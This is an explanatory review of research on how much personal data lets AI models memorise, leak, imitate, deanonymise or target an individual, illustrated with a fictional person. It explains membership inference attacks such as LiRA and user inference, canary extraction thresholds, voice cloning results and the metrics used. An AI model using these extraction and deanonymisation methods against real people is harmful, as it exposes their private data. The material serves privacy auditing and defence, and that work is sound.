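# How much data about one person lets an AI model reproduce, imitate, identify or target them

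## What does it mean for a model to reproduce or target a person?

AI models can reproduce, imitate, identify or target individual people, including people who are not famous. A language model, which writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, may print a real phone number that appeared in its training data. A speech generator can read any sentence aloud in a particular person's voice, working from a short recording. Other systems copy a face or a writing style, estimate how someone would answer a survey question, link an unsigned post to its writer, or adapt a message to its reader. All of these tasks require data about the person, and the amount ranges from a single photograph to hundreds of posts, depending on the task.

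The example here is Hanna Brandt, a fictional person with an ordinary amount of public data. Her phone number appears on twelve web pages. Forty photos of her and a fifteen-second clip of her voice are public, and she has written 300 posts on a forum under a username.

### Where the data enters

Data about Hanna can enter in three places. The first is pretraining, the long initial stage of training in which a developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) on a vast collection of text or images, much of it from the web. Her data can be included without anyone choosing her, as long as a crawler collects the twelve pages. What the model retains in its weights from training is called its parametric memory, and a user can draw on it without supplying any document.

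Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a company's customer emails or one person's photos. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, consider memorisation a greater risk in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the dataset is smaller, is repeated more often, and comes last in training. They think word-for-word repetition of pretraining data is overrated as a threat, particularly for text that occurred fewer than four times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, support the point about order with an experiment that inserted test texts into only one part of a pretraining run. The finished model had no measurable memory of texts inserted in the first quarter, while texts inserted in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

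Reference data are samples of a person that someone supplies when using a model, such as a photo, a voice clip or a set of emails. They don't change the model's weights. Documents that a model fetches from the web while answering also count as reference data, as does a chatbot's "memory" feature, which feeds a user's earlier input into later conversations. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this feature from memorisation in the weights. Users can view and delete entries in the chatbot's memory, which they can't do with weights. A single obscure mention can be enough for a model to find a personal detail when it searches the web. Mireshghallah and Li show a case in which ChatGPT's web research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a page's code.

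The protections that apply also depend on the route. Differential privacy applies to training, and mathematically limits how much one record or one person can change what a training process produces. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and using only the personal data a purpose needs, and can apply to all three routes.

### What can come out

The least a model can reveal about a person is that it was trained on their data. In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a record tries to determine whether it was in the training set by comparing the model's response to it with the response to records from outside that set. A positive result can itself be harmful. KC and colleagues point out that if the training data came from a hospital, it reveals that the person was a patient. The data usually entered through pretraining or fine-tuning, but Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues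 (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, also ran these attacks against document collections that a model searches while in use.

Extraction means getting a model to output training data it has memorised in its parameters, such as facts about a person. The attacker does not know these facts beforehand. Detecting that a record was in the training data does not show that it can be extracted. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used a membership test that separated training records from other records almost perfectly in several models. The same test did little better than guessing at predicting which training records an attacker could extract.

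Imitation produces new material that others recognise as a particular person's face, voice or style, without copying any one training item. To imitate someone like Hanna, people usually give a model reference data or fine-tune it. Famous people are easier to imitate because the model has already learned a good deal about them in pretraining. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) note in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* that many earlier studies of style imitation chose canonical authors and politicians, whose large public output may have made their styles easier to reproduce than those of ordinary writers.

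The remaining outcomes depend less on memorisation. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish memorisation, where a model reproduces training examples, from inference, where it derives something from the context it is given. A digital twin is a model that receives one person's data and answers new questions as that person would, even if those answers don't appear in the data. Deanonymisation links an unsigned text or a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account, for example Hanna's forum username to her name. Both usually work from reference data. For a twin, this is interview transcripts or past survey answers, and for deanonymisation it is the unsigned text together with writings by candidate authors or web search.

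Tailoring a message also relies mostly on reference data, such as a short profile or a sample of posts. Its success is harder to measure than the other outcomes. A tester can check a phone number against the training data, but needs an experiment on people to find out whether a tailored message changes what they think or do.

Researchers have not studied these outcomes evenly. In computer science, they have measured what models memorise much more often than what models can work out. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading machine learning, language processing and security conferences between 2016 and 2025. They put 48.4% under leakage of training data, 5.8% under inferring personal attributes and 0.2% under gathering scattered public facts about someone. The count misses work on persuasion or survey prediction in other fields.

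### Thresholds and dose-response curves

A threshold is the amount of data at which a model or an attacker reaches a stated success rate, for a stated task, model and test. It is one point on a dose-response curve, which plots the success rate against the amount of data about the person. The curve also helps to establish cause, because an effect that rises with the dose is hard to attribute to anything else. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) applies this reasoning to test samples that had leaked into the training data. Scores on those samples rose with every pass over the training set, while scores on all other samples stayed within half a point.

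Noor and colleagues measured such a curve for contact details. They fine-tuned four small language models on data containing 800 canaries, which are artificial secrets that experimenters place in training data a known number of times. Each canary was an email address or phone number that appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker supplied the text that came just before the secret and succeeded if the secret appeared in the output. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the success rate was 16.4% at five copies, 64.4% at ten and 94.7% at twenty.

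The threshold for that model is therefore ten copies if success means extracting half of the canaries, and twenty if it means extracting nine in ten. The figure of ten is approximate, because the halfway point lies somewhere between five and ten copies and the experiment tested nothing in between. A criterion of any extraction at all is less reliable still, because a single vulnerable canary can meet it, and for several models the result changed from one training run to the next. Noor and colleagues therefore treat the whole curve as their main result. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise takes two thresholds from one curve, for bibliographic records. Recall begins to replace invention at the first, and above the second, at 1,248 citations, the model gives the records almost word for word.

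The result depends as much on the test as on the cut-off. Wei and colleagues detected a statistical trace of inserted Wikipedia passages at four copies, but a test for verbatim reproduction showed a difference only at sixteen or more.

The threshold also depends on the model. With the same canaries and number of training passes, Gemma-2-2B also passed the halfway mark by ten copies, but Gemma-3-1B needed fifty. VaultGemma-1B, which its developers pretrained with differential privacy, reached only 45.8% at fifty.

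An attacker's success also depends on what they already know. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, sixteen copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of the rest to infer a missing detail almost perfectly. Accuracy fell significantly when the attacker knew only the person's name.

The chance of recovering Hanna's phone number depends heavily on such conditions. Makhlouf and colleagues sent 315,000 prompts to seven older language models and checked the output against real phone numbers in the pretraining data. They recovered 3.0% of the numbers that occurred 6 to 13 times, a range that includes Hanna's twelve. In the LLaMA experiment, the recovery rate was 64.4% with ten copies. These results do not conflict, because the experiments tested different things. Noor and colleagues planted their secrets during fine-tuning and gave the attacker the exact words that preceded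 each one. Makhlouf and colleagues looked for any phone numbers the models would produce from pretraining data, without targeting a particular person. They also did not test whether the output connected a number with its owner, a connection that somebody looking for Hanna would need.

Whether an imitation succeeds also depends on who judges it. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. When one recording was genuine and the other was an AI clone of the same voice, 41% of responses were "different", but listeners also matched two genuine recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that the median listener matched clone and original in 83.3% of trials, and two genuine clips in 100%. If 80% of judgments had to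 be "same", the clones in the 2025 study would roughly pass, while even the genuine recordings in *VIPBench* would fail.

Software judges imitations by different criteria than people do. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice check, if its developers trained it only on speaker labels, would accept some clones that human listeners take for someone else. To compare writing styles, Gupta and Ishihara used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between two lists. An imitation succeeds if its distance from the author's sample is below about 0.26, the cut-off that best separates pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro did best of six models on this measure, but largely by reusing whole sentences and phrases from the sample. Such copying reduces the distance but doesn't count as imitation under the definition given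 above.

### Appearances and exposures

Training can process each appearance of a person in a dataset more than once. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, so a single record produces three exposures over three epochs. Noor and colleagues count copies in the data, but they trained for three epochs and kept the best intermediate version of each model, so their "ten copies" could mean up to thirty exposures.

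Other studies count exposures directly. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) does so for models that forecast numerical series. One model, Chronos, needed 20 to 40 exposures before it showed memorisation, depending on the statistical test. In another, TimesFM, about half of the planted items stood out after ten exposures, the lowest number in the main run. A third, Moirai, showed no memorisation at any number tested. A model can be exposed to an item far fewer times than the item appears in the training data. When training draws random excerpts from long series, a particular stretch of 576 days comes up as an exact excerpt in only about one of every 551 draws.

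Developers often remove duplicate web pages before training, so if Hanna's twelve pages are copies of one directory entry, the model may process her number once or twice. If the copies remain and the developer trains for three epochs, the model processes the number 36 times. Rewording gives little protection, since Wei and colleagues still recovered personal details from a model whose training data contained only paraphrased versions of each biography.

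### Hits and false alarms

Measures of detection and identification must also count wrong flags, because a test that flags everybody will include every correct match. Suppose a developer trained a model on data from 100 people in a group of 1,000, and a membership test flags 150 of the group, 60 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | share of real members flagged as members | 60 of 100, or 60% |
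| False positive rate | share of non-members wrongly flagged | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Precision | share of guesses made that are right | 60 of 150, or 40% |
| Recall | share of all findable people who are correctly found | 60 of 100, or 60% |

Recall and the true positive rate are the same here. Precision, unlike the other measures, depends on how rare members are. If the same test runs on 100,000 people, of whom 100 are still members, it again finds 60 of them but raises 9,990 false alarms. Precision drops to 0.6%, although the true and false positive rates haven't changed. A method tested on a small pool of candidates, whether possible members or people who may have written a text, can therefore look far better than it would on the open internet.

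Most tests produce a score, and the tester chooses how high it must be to flag a person. AUC ("area under the curve") summarises the test's performance across all possible cutoffs. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and random guessing gives 0.5. If two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

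Averages of this kind can mislead. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examines a simple attack on an image classifier that was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than random guessing. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At 0.1%, this attack found no members. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on the same set of images both had an AUC of about 0.81, but one identified many more members at very low false positive rates.

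## How many of a person's records reveal that a model was trained on them?

A membership test judges whether a model was trained on a particular record, such as one of Hanna's forum posts. The evidence is the model's loss on the post, which measures how badly the model predicts it. The loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, given the text before it. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the texts a model was trained on, so the simplest test, called the loss attack, flags every text whose loss falls below a fixed cut-off.

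This raises many false alarms, because some texts are easy for any model, as Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) explain in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. "Thanks, that worked for me" has a low loss whether or not Hanna's post was in the training data, while a post full of rare place names can keep a high loss even after training. The usual remedy is a reference model, which resembles the target but did not have the post in its training data. The attacker then scores the difference between the two:

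score(x) = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)

Both models give an easy text a high probability, so its score stays near zero. A clearly positive score suggests that the target's training data included the text.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses many reference models to estimate the scores to expect for a particular record if the model was trained on it and if it wasn't. The attack has five steps.

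1. The attacker trains many models with the same design and procedure as the target, some on data that includes the record and some on data that does not.
2. The attacker scores the record with each model. For a classifier, the score is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the model's confidence in the right answer. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that this transformation makes the scores follow roughly a bell curve.
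3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The attacker scores the record with the target model and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
5. If this ratio exceeds a cut-off, which the attacker sets according to how many false alarms are tolerable, the attacker flags the record as a member.

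Suppose that models trained with Hanna's post score 1 on average, models trained without it score 0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 1.5, the ratio is about 2.7, meaning that score is about 2.7 times as likely if the post was in the training data as if it wasn't.

Early attacks used one threshold for all records, whereas LiRA compares each record with two curves of its own, one from models trained with the record and one from models trained without it. Carlini and colleagues found LiRA ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that takes less compute because it needs only the models trained without the record. That version still requires training reference models, and training even one large language model can cost too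 much for a research group.

### One record in a pretrained model

Researchers therefore mostly tested large language models with attacks that needed less computation and used only the target model's own output. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that these attacks often did little better than guessing. They took members from the training portion of the Pile, an open collection of text, and non-members from its test portion, so the two groups were very similar. Ilić and colleagues attribute the weak results to huge training sets and few passes over them, which leave little trace of any single text.

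Other studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 for similar attacks. Many of them used benchmarks such as WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members are articles from after 2023. The two groups mention different events and people. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an earlier finding that a classifier that only counts words can separate such groups almost perfectly without using the language model. A high AUC on these benchmarks may therefore show only that the attack can tell old articles from new ones.

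The problem is hard to avoid with commercial models, because their developers don't publish the training data. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, tested OpenAI models by giving them the start of a text and measuring how much their continuations overlapped with the rest. They reported that the attack worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o than on older ones. But they acknowledged that WikiMIA has this flaw, and built another test from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles.

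Most of the attacks' apparent success disappears when the texts being compared are better matched. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts the Pythia models processed before a certain point in training with texts they processed after it. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on wording and, where it could, on date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, but curated maths problems accounted for much of that, and results on ordinary pretraining data were about 0.6. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42, more than the effect of membership in most of its tests.

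These results left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models held too little evidence. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models and ran LiRA at full strength. The attack clearly beat guessing, but for models trained for one pass over a dataset of the size recommended for them, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The AUC for the largest model, with about a billion weights, was 0.553. More passes helped the attack. Training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

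Many of LiRA's decisions about individual texts were close to arbitrary. It had about a 50% chance of correctly identifying a typical training text, and shuffling the training data differently could have changed its decision.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure more directly. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched in source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the final pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training data and data order are public, with the chosen documents inserted. The released model, which had the same training except for the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

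A single exposure left a trace. Among documents new to the model, the inserted one gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. With the twin as the reference, the test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 3.8% of members. If 2 in every 1,000 candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents it flagged at that rate would be false alarms.

No real attacker has such a twin. The AUC was 0.745 when the reference was instead a second run of the same training recipe. It fell to 0.603 when the reference was the public version of the model from before the final training stage, and to at most 0.566 without any reference.

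Short, formulaic posts were much easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each source, they detected 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 5.5% of scientific papers. Hanna's forum posts are probably more like the Stack Exchange posts, but the 52.0% rate depended on having the twin and a set of similar posts known not to be in the training data.

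Repetition also makes detection easier. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of scientific papers detected was 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. Detecting half of them therefore takes between four and eight exposures. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each exposure level. Later training as a chatbot did not remove the evidence, since 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained.

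### One record in a fine-tuned model

Attackers do far better on fine-tuned models, which memorise more of their data and often have a public base model that can serve as the reference.

Even in fine-tuning, most of the change in a model has nothing to do with any single record. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 educational texts for three epochs. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on those texts and by 0.331 on similar texts outside the training set, because the model had learned the subject's vocabulary. A few technical terms with very large drops can dominate the average and hide the small difference between texts that were in the training set and texts that weren't.

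Chen and colleagues therefore compare the two models within short windows of text. Each window counts as one vote for or against membership, however large the difference, so a single odd word can't decide the result. Across eleven datasets, this method had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 14.6% of members, while the earlier attack found 5.2%.

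Ilić and colleagues identified more training passages by looking only at tokens where the model's first guess was wrong. Fine-tuning often raises the probability of the correct token there, even if another token remains more likely. On GPT-2, a small older model, they identified 66.3% of the Wikipedia training passages at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack.

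The method of fine-tuning can matter more than the attack. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles by updating all its weights, the same test identified 82.6% of the training articles. It identified 1.5% when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

### Adding up many records

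Most people leave more than one record, and weak evidence from each can add up. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves with the same spread, and that members score slightly higher on average. If an attacker averages the scores of n independent records, the gap between the two averages stays the same, but the random spread shrinks by the square root of n. The separation between members and non-members, measured in units of that spread, therefore grows with the square root of n:

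AUC(n) = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For one record with an AUC of 0.55, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126. This value rises to 0.63 with 25 records, giving an AUC of 0.74, and to 1.26 with 100 records, giving an AUC of 0.90.

The calculation assumes that the training data contained either all the records or none. If it contained only half of Hanna's posts, the gap would be half as large, and the attacker would need about four times as many posts.

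Banaei and colleagues' results fit the square-root rule only in part. With the twin as the reference, one document gave an AUC of 0.767, so by the formula ten should have given about 0.99. Averaging the scores of ten randomly chosen documents gave 0.949, and averaging twenty gave 0.990. The separation grew by a factor of about 2.2 from one document to ten, where the rule predicts 3.2. From ten to twenty it grew by 1.42, almost exactly the predicted square root of two. The rule probably fit better there because averages of many scores come closer to bell curves than the scores of single documents did. With the public earlier version of the model as the reference, ten documents gave an AUC of only 0.771.

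Those documents had different authors and subjects, but Hanna's posts share her vocabulary, her interests and perhaps a signature, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, then n records from one person provide only as much evidence as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of records would provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

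| Number of records | AUC if independent | AUC if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

For all 300 of Hanna's posts, a modest correlation makes the difference between near certainty and a weak hint.

### From records to a person

User inference is an attack that tests whether a model was trained on any of a person's data. The attacker needs samples of the person's writing, but these don't have to be in the training set. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small open model, on some users' data and left out other users. They set aside a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker, who averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and base models over those texts.

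| Dataset | What counts as a user | Users | Median texts per user | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | sender's address | 136 | 279 | 0.88 |
| CC News | website | 2,839 | 87 | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | username | 5,194 | 144 | 0.56 |

Hanna's forum account most resembles those of the Reddit users, whom the attack could barely detect. Kandpal and colleagues show mathematically that a user is easier to detect if they contribute a larger share of the training data or write less like everyone else. Both apply to the Enron senders, because there were few of them and their emails contain names and signatures. Even with an AUC of 0.88 for these senders, the attack could not confidently tell whether a particular person's emails were in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, it found only 4.4% of the Enron users whose emails were.

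Giving the attacker more text helped less than the square-root rule would suggest. On Enron, one email gave an AUC of 0.73. On CC News, the AUC rose from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with fifty, while fifty independent articles would have given about 0.98. By the formula for correlated records, fifty articles from one website helped the attacker as much as between two and three independent ones.

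The number of texts in the training data mattered more. Kandpal and colleagues created canary users by inserting the same ten-token phrase into every document of a real CC News user. The AUC was 0.77 when the training data included 100 documents per canary user, and close to 0.5 when it included five. Repeating even a five-token phrase, about the length of a short email signature, increased the risk, raising the AUC on CC News from 0.63 to 0.69. Differential privacy can limit the success of such tests, but a limit that covers one record is weaker for someone who contributed hundreds.

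### When bias adds up too

Averaging over more posts reduces random error but not systematic error, so it can make a false positive more likely. Suppose Hanna's posts were not in the training data, but the developer used many other posts from the same forum. The model may then predict her posts slightly better than the posts an attacker uses for comparison. If this raises her scores by a tenth of their standard deviation, and the attacker sets the cut-off for a false positive rate of 1%, the actual false positive rate is 1.3% with one post, 9% with 100 independent posts and 28% with 300.

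In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, this kind of bias was larger than the effect under study. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers, and the model also became better at predicting papers they had not inserted. This indirect gain was almost twice the extra gain from including a paper. When they compared 13 papers from outside the training data with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. With properly matched pairs and the twin as the reference, 13 documents were enough to detect real members 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

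Other ways of pooling scores don't remove this bias. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (2026) mentions a method that uses trimmed averages, which discard the most extreme scores. Trimming limits the effect of a few odd records, but it doesn't correct an error that all of a person's records share.

### Asking a model about a person

Entity-level inference doesn't require any of a person's writing. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) gave a model a name and up to 20 related names, dates or places, and asked who the person was. They asked the question in several forms, for example with the clues reordered, and measured how similar the answers were. If a model has learned facts about someone, its answers should agree with each other more often. The method uses only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

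With 20 clues, the AUC for people was 0.97 on OpenLLaMA-7B and 0.938 on Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model. In preliminary tests, accuracy rose sharply with the number of clues up to about 20 and then levelled off.

These figures are probably too optimistic for someone like Hanna. The members were people with their own Wikipedia pages, while the non-members were invented by joining halves of two real names and taking clues from unrelated pages. A model could give consistent answers about the members partly because their clues belong together, even if it had retained nothing about them. Qwen's answers sometimes described the clues for invented people as a random assortment. A fairer test would compare real private individuals who were in the training data with similar ones who were not, and give each person clues that fit together.

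### What a positive or negative result means

A positive user-level result means that the training data probably included something Hanna wrote, or a lot of text very similar to hers. It is less specific than a positive result for a single post because it doesn't show which text was included or what it contained. It can still be harmful if being in the dataset is revealing in itself, as it is with hospital records.

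Like Noor and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues found that high membership scores did not predict extraction. They could not extract any of the training examples that LiRA had identified most confidently. Maricato (2026) found in *Leak It* that average membership scores can hide a minority of documents whose personal details a model does reproduce.

A negative result is weak evidence that a record was absent from the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the test by Banaei and colleagues missed 96% of the documents that appeared only once in the training data, even when it used a nearly perfect reference model.

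## How often must a person appear in training data before a model can repeat facts about them?

A model can carry a statistical trace of Hanna's data without being able to repeat any of it. The number of appearances needed for repetition depends on the stage of training at which the data appears and on what counts as repeating a fact. When experimenters planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, small models could complete half of them after anywhere from about five to more than fifty copies. The same number of copies has less effect in pretraining because there is far more other text. A model that can finish a sentence from its training data sometimes can't answer a plain question about the fact in that sentence.

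### What counts as extraction

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as a property of the trained model and extraction as its observable consequence. If training encoded a text strongly enough in the model's weights, the model may output that text. To test for this, experimenters usually give the model the words that came before a detail in a training document and check whether it continues with exactly that detail. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same text.

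In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues proposed a definition of memorisation that also takes rarity into account. They call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from a model and it appears in at most k training documents. A phone number that a model repeats from a single page is 1-eidetic memorised, which is more worrying than a slogan that it repeats from thousands of pages. Later papers use the term more loosely. Wei and colleagues, for example, apply it to passages that a model continues exactly for 100 tokens after a 50-token prompt.

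Canaries make such tests more precise, because experimenters know how often each secret occurs and can compare it with similar secrets that they left out. Carlini, Liu and colleagues used this comparison in 2019 to define an exposure score, which is different from the number of exposures during training:

exposure score = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The candidates are possible secrets in the same format, ranked by the probability the model assigns them. Among 1,024 candidates, a canary ranked first scores 10 and one ranked 512th scores 1. If the model has retained nothing of the canary, the rank is random and the score averages about 1.4.

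Greedy decoding can miss a detail the model has nearly memorised. Suppose Hanna's number has ten digits and each is a separate token. At nine positions the model gives the correct digit a probability of 95%, but at the other it gives the correct digit 40% and a wrong digit 50%. Greedy decoding always produces the wrong number. If the model instead picks each token at random according to its probability, it produces the right number in about 25% of attempts (0.95⁹ × 0.4).

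A definition by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues from 2025, which Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) restate in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, covers such cases. A text is (n, p)-extractable if n independent attempts produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts needed is:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

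For Hanna's number, eight attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker who doesn't know the number would still have to work out which answer was right.

A correct output doesn't always prove memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a suitable prompt can get a model to output almost any string, and that a model can add two numbers correctly even if that sum wasn't in its training data. Similarly, a model can guess a personal fact correctly, for example by inferring someone's nationality from their surname.

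### The early findings

By 2022, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel had found that models regenerate duplicated training text much more often than text that occurs once. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues had also found that memorisation increases with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Noor and colleagues summarise these findings.

These studies mostly relied on duplicates already in the training data. Text that occurs often on the web may differ from rare text in other ways, and Wei and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. Experiments that plant text at random avoid this problem.

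### Secrets planted in fine-tuning data

In the November 2026 experiment that produced the dose-response curve above, Noor and colleagues planted the 800 canaries among 75,000 other training examples. In some of these, the model had to classify news or compare sentences, and in 35,000 it had to list all the personal information in a text. Each canary example was a passage that broke off just before an email address or phone number, which the model had to supply. With repetitions, the canaries came to 8,450 examples, about a tenth of the training set.

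All four models trained for three epochs at the same learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights. The table gives the share of canaries extracted with greedy decoding, averaged over three training runs without privacy protection.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
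| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

At ten copies, the extraction rate ranged from zero to 88% across models of similar size. The decoding method affected the rate much less. When Noor and colleagues made ten random attempts per canary with each model, the rate for LLaMA at ten copies was 60.8%.

Each column of the table covers different canaries, so the ones repeated fifty times might by chance have been easier to memorise. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 canaries at five frequencies. The extraction rate rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten, 95% with twenty and 98% (49 of the 50 canaries) with fifty. In this setting, the repetition itself caused the increase.

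The thresholds also depend on the training settings. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues used separate settings for each model, chosen for good performance on the ordinary tasks. With those settings, Gemma-3-1B repeated 93.6% of canaries that appeared ten times, compared with 1.1% in the table. It also repeated 29.8% of those that appeared once, although this figure varied widely between runs. VaultGemma's rate at ten copies rose from 0% to 95.8%. Its differentially private pretraining doesn't protect data added in fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records therefore can't take a safe number of repetitions from someone else's experiment with the same model.

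The membership test predicted extraction little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.544, while the loss and the exposure score reached about 0.69.

The number of copies predicts extraction much better than the loss does. Going by the rates in the table, ranking LLaMA's canaries only by how often they occurred would give an AUC of about 0.96, compared with 0.695 for the loss. Canaries in this experiment occurred between one and fifty times, and the advantage would shrink in a dataset where most people appear about equally often. A developer can count copies before training, but an outside attacker usually can't.

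### Names in hospital records

By contrast, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) called frequency a poor predictor of memorisation in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which Noor and colleagues also used, on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They then compared how often each name occurred in the training data with how often the model produced it. A straight line fitted to the results explained less than 24% of the variation.

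Szep and colleagues suspect that the text surrounding a detail and the detail's usefulness for the task matter more than how often it appears. Details in document headers were among the most frequent in the data but irrelevant to the task, and the model memorised them only when they raised the learning rate about tenfold.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between natural and controlled frequency. A canary inserted fifty times follows the same words each time, and the attacker prompts the model with those words. A surname that occurs fifty times in hospital records may belong to several patients and doctors and follow fifty different phrases, so the model gets little training on producing the name after any one of them. Natural frequency is also correlated with position, as the headers show.

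The training task differed too. Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the secrets. In the hospital experiment, the model was trained to write a follow-up plan for the patient, and names appeared in its input but never in the answers it had to produce. This difference may matter more than the kind of frequency, because the task did little to reward retaining the names.

The counting method also weakens the hospital result. For the frequency comparison, Szep and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens of context plus the first letter of the name, and counted every output that matched any name in the dataset. The fine-tuned model produced 11,754 names, but the original model already produced 9,638 before fine-tuning on the records. Many of the matches were therefore probably common names that the model would have suggested anyway, and there's little reason to expect matches of that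 kind to closely track how often a name appeared in the training data. When only the correct name for each gap counted, the fine-tuned model got 91 right with the first letter and one without it.

Szep and colleagues also tested other tasks, prompt lengths and ways of counting, but the 24% figure comes from a single combination of these, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes to the disagreement. The hospital study shows that frequency alone is a weak guide in messy real records, but it is much weaker evidence that repetition has no effect on memorisation. The canary experiment would be closer to Hanna's situation if a company trained a chatbot to give out contact details, while the hospital study would be closer if the company used her emails only to train a system that sorts complaints.

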